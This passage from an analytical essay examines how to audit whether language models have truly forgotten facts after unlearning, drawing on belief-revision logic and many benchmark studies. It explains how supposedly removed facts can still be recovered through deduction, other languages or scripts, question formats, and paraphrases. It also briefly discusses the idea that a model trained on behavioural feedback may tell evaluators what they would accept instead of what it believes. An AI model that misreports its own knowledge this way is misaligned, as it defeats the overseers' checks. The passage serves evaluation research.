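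An auditor could deduce consequences from the statements using chosen rules and count everything derived as known. Full classical closure would be a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues found that the 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 are about 75% accurate and that inconsistency is a major problem. Once ordinary rules make two of the statements contradict each other, the closed set contains every sentence about Camila, including ones the network would never output. In the paper on the original crawl, "belief base" is described as just as good a name as "knowledge base". It is the better name in the logicians' sense, because a belief base is just a list.

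### Why a threshold fails

A network gives probabilities, and a set of sentences needs a yes or no for each. The obvious rule is to count a sentence as known if its probability is at least 0.9. Suppose two facts are independent and the network gives each a probability of 0.92. Both pass. Their conjunction has a probability of

$$0.92 \times 0.92 = 0.8464,$$

or about 0.85, and fails. The readout then reports that the network knows each fact but not both together, which no belief set allows. Levesque's explicit beliefs do not allow it either, although they permit many other failures to draw conclusions.

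Adding the missing conjunctions makes the readout worse. Nine independent facts at 0.92 have a joint probability of 0.47, so the readout would include a sentence that is more likely false than true. In the lottery paradox, a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, so "this ticket loses" has a probability of 0.99 for every ticket. Accepting all 100 sentences contradicts the fact that one ticket wins.

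Moving the threshold elsewhere between 0 and 1 does not help, because if two independent facts each have a probability exactly at the threshold, their conjunction falls below it. A threshold of 1 would avoid the problem, but the usual output function of a language network gives every possible next word a probability above 0, so no answer reaches 1.

If the family rule is certain, and a and b are independent facts at 0.92, then c can have a probability as low as 0.85. The readout then lists c as unknown, although nobody has removed anything and all the premises are still there. Conversely, an unlearning method that lowers c from 0.91 to 0.89 would count as making the network forget it. A readout can instead report the probabilities, but then someone has to decide how low a probability counts as forgetting.

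It is not obvious which probability to use. Hase and colleagues point out that a network can express 80% confidence in an answer in two ways. It can give the answer a probability of 0.8, or it can give a probability of 1 to the answer followed by the words "I am 80% sure of it". An edit may change one without changing the other.

### One belief behind many answers

A network's answers can also change with the wording. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the beliefs of language networks depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and that such networks readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a network names Wyatt as Camila's child but denies that Camila is Wyatt's parent, the readout needs a rule for the conflict. Paraphrase tests look for such conflicts systematically. Under a rule that requires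 the right answer for every wording, c would count as forgotten as soon as one wording failed. For erasure, the cautious rule is to count c as known if any wording elicits it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the answers as noisy measurements of one hidden belief. They put 16 questions to each network about each of 500 cases, in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments turned out. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or a bet. For each case, Smolin and Wilder estimated a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and assumed that the probability of a "yes" decision on question j follows

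$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}_j) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When $\beta_j$ is above 0, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and each question has its own cut-off. If the network's answers had nothing in common, a z estimated from some of them would not help predict the rest.

For highly capable networks, it predicted the rest well, correctly ordering 80% to 95% of the answers that could be compared, where guessing would give 50%. In the best networks, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers together. Weaker networks changed their decisions with the framing, and often needed a stronger belief to act when the same decision was presented as a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest network whose cut-offs Smolin and Wilder illustrate.

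The result suggests that inconsistency across wordings partly reflects limited capability and may matter less for future readouts. But each question came with a description of the patient, the game or the experiment, so the study mostly measures judgements that a network forms from a prompt rather than what is in its weights. Smolin and Wilder also let two networks write out reasoning before they answered, and about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the network had written. A readout therefore has to fix how much reasoning the network can do before answering, and ideally repeat that reasoning several times.

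### Whether there are beliefs to read out

Hase and colleagues question whether a language network has beliefs of its own. It might be more like a simulator of the many people whose writing it learned from. The beliefs would then belong to whichever character the prompt calls up, and an edit might change one character's beliefs and not another's. It might also be like a database, in which case consistency is the developers' job. But developers train chatbots to make true and consistent statements, and some philosophers think this is enough for a chatbot to have beliefs. Hase and colleagues leave the matter open. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that having a belief takes more than carrying information, because beliefs have their own standards of correctness. A database would have trouble meeting this condition.

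For some philosophers, the readout comes close to defining what the network knows. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has the belief and is rational. Smolin and Wilder use this idea as a test without endorsing it as a theory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a related view, dispositionalism, and quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. If a network no longer acts on c in any circumstances, a dispositionalist needs no further evidence that it has lost the belief.

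However, "any circumstances" covers far more than an auditor's questions. A network that outputs Wyatt's name when asked in Turkish but not in English is still disposed to output it. So even if behaviour as a whole defines knowledge, a list of questions only samples that behaviour.

Others think behaviour is only evidence of what a network knows. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that what language networks do depends partly on internal representations, not only on memorization and table look-up. If so, a network could still represent c when none of its answers reveal it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling such a representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Use means roughly that the network's output has to depend on the representation. This is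 a sensible requirement for belief, but it is risky to judge erasure by it, because someone with access to the weights might extract a trace of c that no longer affects the output.

*Inside-Out* (2025) gives evidence for a gap of this kind. It measures a network's knowledge of a question by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and counting how often a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. The score can be external, based for instance on the probability of each answer, or internal, computed from the network's internal state. The network has hidden knowledge if some internal score does better than every external one, and the results strongly indicate that this happens. A readout based on answers alone would then miss part of what the network knows.

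Asking a network what it knows does not reliably reveal what it knows. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many people it knew, it denied knowing any individuals, while the statements from GPT-4.1 covered 1.2 million. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce a system that reports its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. The system might instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true, which can match the honest answers during training. After an attempt to erase c, a network trained this way might deny knowing c because c is gone or because its evaluators would accept a denial.

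## Whether the forgotten fact can still be deduced

Suppose a network has really lost c, but still answers that Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Anyone who knows how families work can deduce c from these answers. Wu and colleagues call removing only c superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning also removes enough other facts that c can no longer be deduced.

Their definition starts from a list F of the facts a network knows and a fixed set R of rules. Let $\Omega(F, R)$ be the deductive closure, that is, F and everything the rules yield from it. An unlearning method that removes the facts in U deeply unlearns the target k if

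$$k \notin \Omega(F \setminus U,\; R),$$

where $F \setminus U$ is what remains of F. Removing everything would satisfy this condition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing all of such a set deeply unlearns k, but removing only part of it does not.

For the family, let F contain a, b, c and nine biographical facts, namely the birth year, birthplace and job of each of Wyatt, Xavier and Camila. The only rule is $a \wedge b \rightarrow c$. The two minimal sets are $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, c\}$. Both contain c because c is itself in F, and each contains one premise of the rule.

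Two scores measure how close a method comes. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method has removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the network retains. In the family example, ten facts always fall outside the set.

| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Does c still follow? |
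| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes, from a and b |
| a and b | 0.5 | 0.9 | yes, c is still on the list |
| b and c | 1.0 | 1.0 | no |
| a, b and c | 1.0 | 0.9 | no |
| b, c and all three jobs | 1.0 | 0.7 | no |

Recall is 1 exactly when the method has deeply unlearned the target fact k. If k no longer follows from the remaining facts, one can put the removed facts back one at a time, skipping any that would make k follow again. The facts still missing at the end form a minimal set, and the method removed all of them. So if recall is below 1, k can still be deduced, even when a method scores 0.9 by removing nine facts of a ten-fact minimal set.

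### Contraction with the rules held fixed

The facts and rules left after removing a minimal set form a remainder. They do not imply k, but putting back any one removed fact would make k follow again, since otherwise a smaller removal would have been enough. The set $\{a,\; b,\; c,\; a \wedge b \rightarrow c\}$ has three remainders. Two contain the rule and either a or b, and these correspond to the two minimal sets. The third, $\{a, b\}$, omits the rule, which deep unlearning does not allow.

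Minimal deep unlearning is therefore contraction of a belief base in which the rules are too entrenched to give up. The match with classical logic is exact because the rules are Horn clauses, and applying them repeatedly yields every atomic fact that follows. If the rule is fixed, the kernels left to cut are $\{c\}$ and $\{a, b\}$, so c must be removed, along with a or b. (Ribeiro and Wassermann call the choice of what to cut an "incision function" in *On the Relation Between Remainder Set and Kernel*.) Wu and colleagues do not rank the facts, so a method gets full marks whether it removes the marriage or the fact of who Wyatt's father is.

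Lin and Reiter's fact forgetting would keep both premises and make an exception to the rule for Camila and Wyatt. That might suit a network that decides on pensions and must not take Camila's child into account, provided that nobody can question it about a and b. It does not suit a chatbot, because the exception would exist only inside the network and users would apply the rule without it. The exception might also draw users' attention to the missing fact, since the network could work out parentage in every other family. For a network whose users know the rule, deep unlearning is the better definition.

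### Removing one fact out of seven hundred

Wu and colleagues tested the definition on invented data, because real knowledge bases had too many gaps. They made up 100 people across four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. The family relationships are connected by 48 rules. They trained four networks on the facts, written as questions and answers, such as "Who is Quentin Perry to Richard Perry?" with the answer "Child". They then picked 55 target facts, five for each of eleven relationships, and tried to remove them one at a time.

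They used four unlearning methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses training, so that each step increases the error on the target.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the target's answer compared with the original network, and limits how far the network can drift.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the network heavily on the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
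- Who's Harry Potter trains a similar copy, but leaves the original weights alone and lowers the probability of words that the copy favours.

Wu and colleagues ran each method at several strengths and recorded its recall and accuracy. On average over the 55 targets, no method reached 0.8 on both scores in any network. Gradient ascent on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 came closest. Once its recall was at least 0.8, its accuracy averaged 0.77, so the network lost roughly 160 other facts when it forgot one. Who's Harry Potter never averaged more than 0.21. Superficial unlearning, which removes only the target, was much easier, and gradient ascent could do it without a significant loss of accuracy. Deep unlearning is harder partly because a single target can require the removal of more than ten facts.

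The threshold of 0.8 is also lenient, since k can still be deduced at any recall below 1. However, the networks are old, dating from 2019 to 2024, and the largest has eight billion parameters. The two larger networks did better than the two smaller ones with every method except Who's Harry Potter, typically by about 0.1 in accuracy, so these figures may be too pessimistic for current networks.

Calculating recall requires finding the minimal set that best matches what the method removed, which can be NP-hard, partly because there can be many minimal sets. If ten separate pairs of premises each yield the target, a minimal set takes one premise from each pair, so there are 1,024 possible minimal sets. Premises can also follow from other facts. If the list includes "Xavier's wife is Camila" and a rule derives b from it, removing b has no effect unless that fact is removed too.

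Wu and colleagues therefore sample the minimal sets. Their program starts with the target and finds every way the rules yield it. For each way that has no premise already marked for removal, the program marks one at random, then treats that premise as it did the target. The marked set may be larger than necessary, so the program goes through it in random order and restores each fact that doesn't make the target deducible again. Repeating the procedure with new random choices produced between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts. Because the sample may miss the best minimal set, the calculated recall can be too low but not too high.

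### Questions that take several steps

Another kind of test is to ask the network a question whose answer depends on the forgotten fact. A network may no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is in. *Breaking Chains* (2024) reports that unlearning methods struggle to prevent such answers when the fact they removed is an intermediate step in the deduction.

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this test from chains of facts to six forms of argument. They built questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books, and applied six unlearning methods to three networks with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their score is the percentage by which accuracy falls, so 100 means the network answers none of the questions correctly, and a negative score means it answers more of them correctly than before.

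| Network and method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Elimination | Modus tollens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, NPO | 28.4 | 25.3 | 4.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, PALU | 80.4 | 67.4 | 79.8 | −0.9 |

In elimination, "it is Wyatt" follows from "Camila's child is Wyatt or Sloane" and "it isn't Sloane". In modus tollens, "not A" follows from "if A, then B" and "not B". PALU, a method that makes the network uncertain about the first words of an answer, did well on direct questions but had no effect on modus tollens. The 48 family rules cover neither kind of inference because they contain no "or" or "not", so a fact deeply unlearned under those rules could still be deduced by elimination.

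However, a correct answer does not prove that the network retains the target fact, because it may have learned the continent of Cruise's country as a separate fact. In a belief base, the continent would be its own entry, and contraction by the nationality could leave it in place. The continent also reveals much less than the country does.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) builds a similar test from Wikidata and ConceptNet, two knowledge graphs, which store each fact as a labelled link between two things. Some questions require two or three steps, and others reverse the target fact, for instance by asking which country a city is the capital of instead of asking for the country's capital. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the answers overlap less with the correct wording. After NPO, Llama 3 8B scored 0.635 on direct questions, 0.406 on questions with several steps and 0.209 on reversed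 ones. The paper's own method, NEDS, scored 1.000 on direct questions and those with several steps, and 0.725 on reversed ones.

NEDS works by suppressing the target while training the network to keep up to ten closely related facts. Nothing in the method prevents those related facts from including a and b. A perfect score on questions with several steps may therefore mean that the network no longer draws the conclusion, although a user still could. This is closer to fact forgetting than to deep unlearning. The benchmark would not reveal the difference, because it selects the unrelated facts that a network should keep so that no path of up to three links connects their objects to the target's. It never requires a choice between a and b. (On Mistral 7B, the score for several steps was already 0.582 before any unlearning, so the 0.999 that NEDS achieved there is less impressive than it looks.)

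### Inferring the target from what the network still says

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, object that hand-written rules miss the way people infer things from clues. Someone who oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions is probably its chief executive, but no strict rule says so. They therefore define forgetting relative to a reasoner. Let G be the facts the network still holds, each with a degree of confidence, and let $f(G, k)$ be how strongly the reasoner can infer k from them. Unlearning succeeds at level $\gamma$ if

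$$f(G, k) \leq \gamma.$$

The tests used o4-mini, an OpenAI network from 2025, as the reasoner. For each of two networks, they used 200 target facts from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph with over a million facts. After unlearning, each network was asked about possible links between the two entities in the target, along paths of up to three steps, and the facts it affirmed with enough confidence were kept. The reasoner saw only those facts and rated from 0 to 5 how far they supported the target. Compared with a test of the target alone, measured effectiveness fell by at least 20% in most cases and by more than 30% in over half of them. For one version of NPO on Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.181 to 0.010, which indicates almost no forgetting.

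In one case, a network's answers had become uncertain about whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. They still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and from these facts the judge inferred the target. The inference is reasonable but not valid, since a company can own buildings by many architects. A rule-based test would probably have missed it. Wei and colleagues compared the judge with three PhD students on 50 targets and found that their assessments correlated strongly. The students sometimes missed paths among 50 to 100 facts, while the judge sometimes missed inferences that took several steps.

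*Making LLMs Truly Forget* uses the same kind of graph to decide which facts to remove. In the family, b links Camila to Xavier and a links Xavier to Wyatt, so cutting either link breaks the path that supports c. Each link is weighted by the network's confidence in that fact. If the confidence is 95% for a and 70% for b, the method removes b. A minimum cut is a set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path. Standard algorithms find one quickly, which avoids the search through minimal sets. In logical terms, the network's confidence serves as the entrenchment ranking.

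The experiments used two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. The table shows the results for gradient ascent. "Paths weakened" is a score from 0 to 1, averaged over all the paths that support a target. "Nearby facts" is the share of questions about other facts in the neighbourhood that the model answered as before.

| Facts removed | Qwen: paths weakened | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: paths weakened | Gemma: nearby facts |
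| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

Removing every supporting fact severely damaged Gemma, while removing only the minimum cut left it largely intact but was much less thorough. Like recall, the score can be high even when the target is still deducible. If nine of the ten paths supporting a fact are broken, the score is 0.9, but the fact can still be deduced through the tenth. The method also cuts only the paths it finds, and on Gemma its search found 1,376 valid paths, compared with 2,794 from a knowledge graph built from the books. It may miss deductions by elimination too, because their premises need not form a path from Camila to Wyatt.

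### Removing training examples

The same problem arises when a developer starts from training examples instead of facts. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* that the examples in a removal request rarely contain all the evidence for the target. They define a support closure, which adds to the request every example whose removal from training would make the target noticeably harder to recover. Calculating it exactly would require retraining the network once for each example.

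Even the exact version can miss duplicated support. If two web pages both state b, removing either one alone changes little, so neither may count as support, although removing both would break the deduction. Logical kernels avoid this problem because they contain sets of premises.

In practice, Khan and colleagues estimate support using shared names, similar wording and similar effects on the network, and then apply weaker forgetting to the related examples. On invented author biographies, GPT-2 Medium leaked the target on about 93% of test prompts when only the requested examples were removed, and on 47% when the related examples were also weakly forgotten. The related examples therefore matter, but forgetting them did not come close to stopping the leaks.

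An auditor also has to know what the retain set contains. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, turned a collection of news articles and the Harry Potter books into knowledge graphs. About a third of the facts in each forget set also appeared in the retain set. Jiang and colleagues excluded these facts, since a network may legitimately keep them, and generated 69,609 questions about the news and 111,855 about the books. An earlier benchmark used only 100 questions, which covered 0.8% of the news facts and 7.1% of the book facts. But they excluded only exact matches. If the retain set states a and b but not c, their audit would count c as a fact to forget, even though anyone could deduce it from data the network is allowed to keep.

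### Rules and background knowledge

Whether a fact is deeply unlearned depends on the chosen rules. The family rule can fail for stepchildren, so an auditor who accepts only strictly valid rules would leave it out, and removing c alone would then be enough. That would be a bad choice for erasure, because most people would still draw the conclusion and would usually be right. The rules should cover what likely users would infer, even where the inference is uncertain.

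Adding rules can only enlarge the deductive closure, so a removal that works against a larger set of rules also works against any part of that set. In this sense, a stronger reasoner can require more forgetting but never less. Wu and colleagues' data also follow a rule that is not among their 48, since they gave each child the father's surname whenever the father was in the family network. A user who notices this pattern can guess *a* from the names Wyatt Ross and Xavier Ross, although none of the 48 rules mentions surnames.

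What users already know matters as much as how they reason. If B is the set of facts that a user knows from elsewhere, the condition becomes

$$k \notin \Omega((F \setminus U) \cup B,\; R).$$

Suppose the marriage is in a public register, so that B contains b. Removing b from the network is then useless, and the network has to lose a instead. This gives a reason, which the family facts alone did not, to prefer the remainder that keeps the public premise and removes the private one. But if some users know only a and others know only b, the network has to lose both. If a user already knows both, no change to the network can satisfy the condition, and it makes sense to require only that the network add nothing to what that user can already deduce. Wei and colleagues instructed their judge to use no outside facts, so their test does not measure this risk.

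A more intelligent reasoner cannot deduce more from a fixed set of rules and facts once another has drawn every conclusion in the closure. Clues, too, can support c only to a certain degree, but nobody knows whether a particular judge has reached that limit. A low score from o4-mini shows that o4-mini could not infer the target, but a stronger reasoner might still infer it from the same facts. Setting $\gamma$ to zero for every possible reasoner would mean removing anything that makes c even slightly more likely, including the surname Ross.

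## Testing a network for the other logical properties

Besides requiring that c can no longer be deduced, the logical definitions restrict how the rest of the knowledge base may change. Five of these restrictions have natural counterparts for networks.

All five properties are claims about every case, whether the cases are other answers, wordings, orders or additions. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but no finite list of questions can confirm it, because an untested question might be a counterexample. A refutation also needs a fixed readout, since a network that picks its words partly at random can change its answer even when its weights stay the same. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, warn that a network can pass one check of unlearning and fail another, so a company could publish only the checks it passed. An auditor should therefore choose the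 questions and keep them from the developer until the unlearning is finished.

### Answers that should not change

Variable forgetting keeps every consequence that does not mention c, so a network should answer every question that isn't about c as it did before. Deep unlearning also has to remove a or b, so an auditor who uses that definition must exempt the removed premise. The developer should name that premise before the test, or they could excuse any loss afterwards.

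Suppose an auditor draws 300 questions at random from a large pool and finds all 300 answers unchanged. If a share p of the answers in the pool had changed, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. For p = 0.01, that is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of change is below about 1%. In general, if all n answers are unchanged, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

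This result is valid but incomplete. One percent of the 100 million statements collected from GPT-4.1 would still be a million statements. The limit also applies only to the pool and doesn't show where in it the changes are. If a pool of 100,000 facts includes 20 about Camila's relatives and unlearning destroys all 20, a random sample of 300 will include none of them about 94% of the time.

Losses do tend to cluster near the target. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, trained networks on 11,600 questions from Wikidata and then tried to remove the 10% of facts with the most popular subjects or the 10% with the least popular. They scored the remaining answers by how many words of the correct answer they contained. For gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were:

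| Facts removed | Retained facts | Facts with the same answer as a target | Facts with the same subject as a target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular | 41% | 56% | 32% |
| Rare | 87% | 77% | 84% |

A network can also do well on this test because it has forgotten nothing. When Borisiuk and colleagues used gradient ascent on popular facts in Gemma 7B, the score on retained facts stayed at 0.50, but the score on the target facts fell only from 0.91 to 0.85.

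Some of the damage comes from how the network learned the facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found it much harder to remove a fact when the same training passage also contained facts to be kept. It was easier to remove all the facts in a passage together, or to remove a fact that had a sentence to itself. *Ascent Fails to Forget* gives a statistical reason for damage. If the forget set is a random part of the training data, a retrained network should do about as well on it as on any other unseen examples. Pushing performance on the forget set below that level therefore also harms performance on new examples.

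So the auditor should test the neighbourhood separately. If there are only a few hundred questions about Camila's relatives, the auditor can ask all of them and avoid sampling error. A question list will still miss changes that nobody thought to ask about. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) searches for those by comparing the outputs of two networks. It found more wrong titles and invented plots after unlearning, as well as more self-contradictory answers and more vague filler in place of facts. With these additions, the test for unchanged answers is quite usable, and it is the only one of the five with a simple margin of error.

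### False replacements

Contraction may only remove beliefs. A network that used to name Wyatt as Camila's child and now names Sloane has lost one belief and gained another, so it fails this requirement.

A network can't lower the probability of one next word without raising others, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. If the probability of "Wyatt" falls from 0.92 to 0.02, the other words gain 0.90 in total. If "Sloane" gains all of it, the network has a new belief under any reasonable readout. If 100 names gain equal shares, each gains less than 0.01, which looks much more like ignorance. The probability can also go to "I don't know", which is a new statement too, but one about the network's own knowledge. Contraction has to allow such statements when an agent can reflect on its beliefs.

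Existing methods often do worse than this. After gradient ascent, one network that Borisiuk and colleagues tested gave the capital of France as "LaBaguette" and the atomic number of hassium as "coffee!!!!". The second answer is better described as damage than as a false belief. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) sorts answers into correct recall, plausible but false content, and content that is fabricated, off-topic or incoherent. Plausible falsehoods matter most for this test because users are likely to believe them.

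Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, count invented answers as failures and also require the network to state that it does not know. None of the nine methods they tested met all their standards. One of their examples is Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. A network treated with RMU, which scrambles the internal representation of the forget set, made up a description of the drug, and one treated with NPO repeated meaningless symbols.

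Refusals also need checking. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions, and some networks treated with gradient-ascent methods chose it often. To test whether the words mattered, they put "I like the weather in California" in the same position. When they shuffled the options, the high rates dropped towards chance, so these networks had mostly been choosing an option by its position. On open questions, some networks refused at first but answered when asked again.

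Standards differ on whether false answers should count against a method. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual standard accepts them, since a retrained network may also make up an answer about someone absent from its training data. The logical standard is stricter, which is better for erasure because replacing a true statement about Camila with a false one hardly protects her. But the test should separate guesses from beliefs. A network that names Sloane in almost every run and wording has a settled belief, while one that names a different child each time is guessing.

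### Other wordings and other languages

Extensionality requires that contracting by logically equivalent sentences give the same result. For networks, this means that the auditor's wording of the question should not affect the verdict on whether c is gone, and the wording of the removal request should not affect the resulting network.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested both on a very large scale, with 174 combinations of language and script and 25 types of paraphrase. They taught networks facts in one language, removed them in that language, and then measured the probability of the correct answer in others. Their measure of what is left is

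$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O},$$

where $p_{FT}$ is the probability before unlearning, $p_U$ the probability afterwards, and $p_O$ the probability in a network that never learned the facts. Removal is $1 - R$, so 100% means that the answer is no more likely than in a network without the facts. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

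| Method | Removal in the original language | Removal with question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Left in the worst language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

Averages are a poor basis for this test because someone looking for the fact needs only one language in which it is still accessible. GradDiff's average removal in other languages is above 100%, so it typically pushed the answer below the level of a network that had never seen the facts, yet about a quarter of the original access remained in the worst language.

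Changing the script of a question can be enough to recover an unlearned answer. In one case, Skow and colleagues removed an author's genre using questions in Hindi written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Results also differed between English wordings. After unlearning, the correct name had a probability of 0.827 in response to a request beginning "Tell me" and 0.621 in response to a direct question.

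The format of the question has a similar effect. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained a network to refuse questions about famous people. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% for ordinary questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and 5% for multiple choice. Gradient ascent lowered it by 49% for fill-in-the-blank and 20% for multiple choice. They attribute the difference between formats to training having suppressed the words of the answer, such as "1947", but not the letter A that stood for it. The order of the options also matters. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested a network on ten four-option questions, with the options in all 24 possible orders. The network's accuracy over the 240 variants was about 95% before unlearning and 47.5% afterwards, while guessing would give 25%.

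One fix is to unlearn the fact in every language, but Skow and colleagues found that this does more damage to retained facts. Unlearning in three well-chosen languages left 8% to 27% less of the fact in the other languages than an average choice did, which helps but is far from enough. Ye and colleagues instead change how the network represents the person. They redirect "Stephen King" to "Donald Trump", so that the network answers questions about King with facts about Trump. This works much better across formats, but it also gives the network many false beliefs about King, so it fails the test for replacements.

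Paraphrases make a strong test because, under the cautious readout, a single wording that elicits c is enough to show that the network has not forgotten it. The auditor should first check that the original network could answer each wording, since a network that never knew the fact in Swahili, for example, cannot have forgotten it in Swahili. The auditor should also report the result for the worst wording along with the average.

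Whether a paraphrase survives also depends on the order in which the network was trained on its data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, taught Llama 3.2 3B two wordings of the same unsafe answers, along with refusals, in six orders. They then used gradient ascent to remove one wording. The other wording also disappeared in two of the six cases and remained in four.

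### The order of requests

If one person asks for the removal of A and another for the removal of B, the order of the requests should not matter. *ICCU* (2026) states this requirement and adds that a new request must not undo an earlier one. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the two updates and $N$ is the network, the strict version of the order requirement is that $U_B(U_A(N))$ and $U_A(U_B(N))$ give the same answers.

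The order of requests never affects the result of variable forgetting, but it can affect the result of contraction. Suppose an agent holds the list $\{a,\; b,\; c,\; a \wedge b \rightarrow c\}$ and would rather keep the rule than a, and a than b. Giving up c removes c and b, and then giving up a leaves only the rule. In the opposite order, giving up a leaves b, c and the rule. Without a, the rule no longer yields c, so giving up c removes only c, and b survives. Whether the agent keeps Camila's marriage therefore depends on the order of the requests, although it made a reasonable choice at every step. A network that fails the strict test of giving the same result in either order may still be contracting properly. A fair test for contraction requires only that both facts be gone at the end in either order. Handling the two requests together would also save b.

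Order also matters in networks because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, show that even the order of examples within one request changes how much a network forgets and how much other knowledge it loses. Starting with the examples the network predicted most confidently did less damage than using a random order.

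In *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the order of whole requests, each of which removed a group of classes from an image classifier. They tied every random choice to its request, so that only the order varied, and measured how far each final network was from one trained on the retained data. When two sequences ended with the same two requests, only 6.9% of the typical difference between their results remained with one method and 10.2% with another. An auditor can't try every order, since even eight requests have 40,320, but for methods like these it makes sense to vary the last few requests first.

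Later requests can also partly reverse earlier ones. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*, removed 50 training images one by one from an image generator. The generator's output became less similar to the first image after they removed it, but in some sequences the similarity rose again as they removed others.

Long sequences of removal requests damage a network whatever order the requests come in. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares removing several sets of facts in succession with removing each from a fresh copy of the network. At a similar level of forgetting, removing them in succession did more damage, and the gap grew as the sequence continued. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), Llama 2 7B scored 27% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives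 25%, after 300 requests handled by gradient ascent. The network trained without the forgotten data scored 47%. Protecting retained knowledge may weaken the forgetting. Over four requests in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), SimNPO lost 37% of its score on retained knowledge. An added training term reduced that drop to 3%, but the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604.

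Mathematical guarantees also have to cover a whole sequence of deletions, not just a single one. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the small error in each approximate deletion can carry over into the next.

Order independence is the only property here that a developer can guarantee by design. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) computes a separate weight change for each request, always starting from the original network, then merges all the changes at once in a way that ignores their order. Tests on 50 requests in the original, reversed and random order therefore necessarily gave identical results. The design proves order independence, which questioning the network cannot do, but it does not show that any of the 50 removals worked. For other methods, running two requests in both orders takes little effort and is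 worth doing, provided the auditor checks whether both facts stay forgotten and does not require the resulting networks to be identical.

### Later text and later training

Strong persistence requires that after a logic program forgets some atoms, it behaves correctly no matter what rules someone adds, as long as those rules do not mention the forgotten atoms. A network can receive additions in its prompt or through further training.

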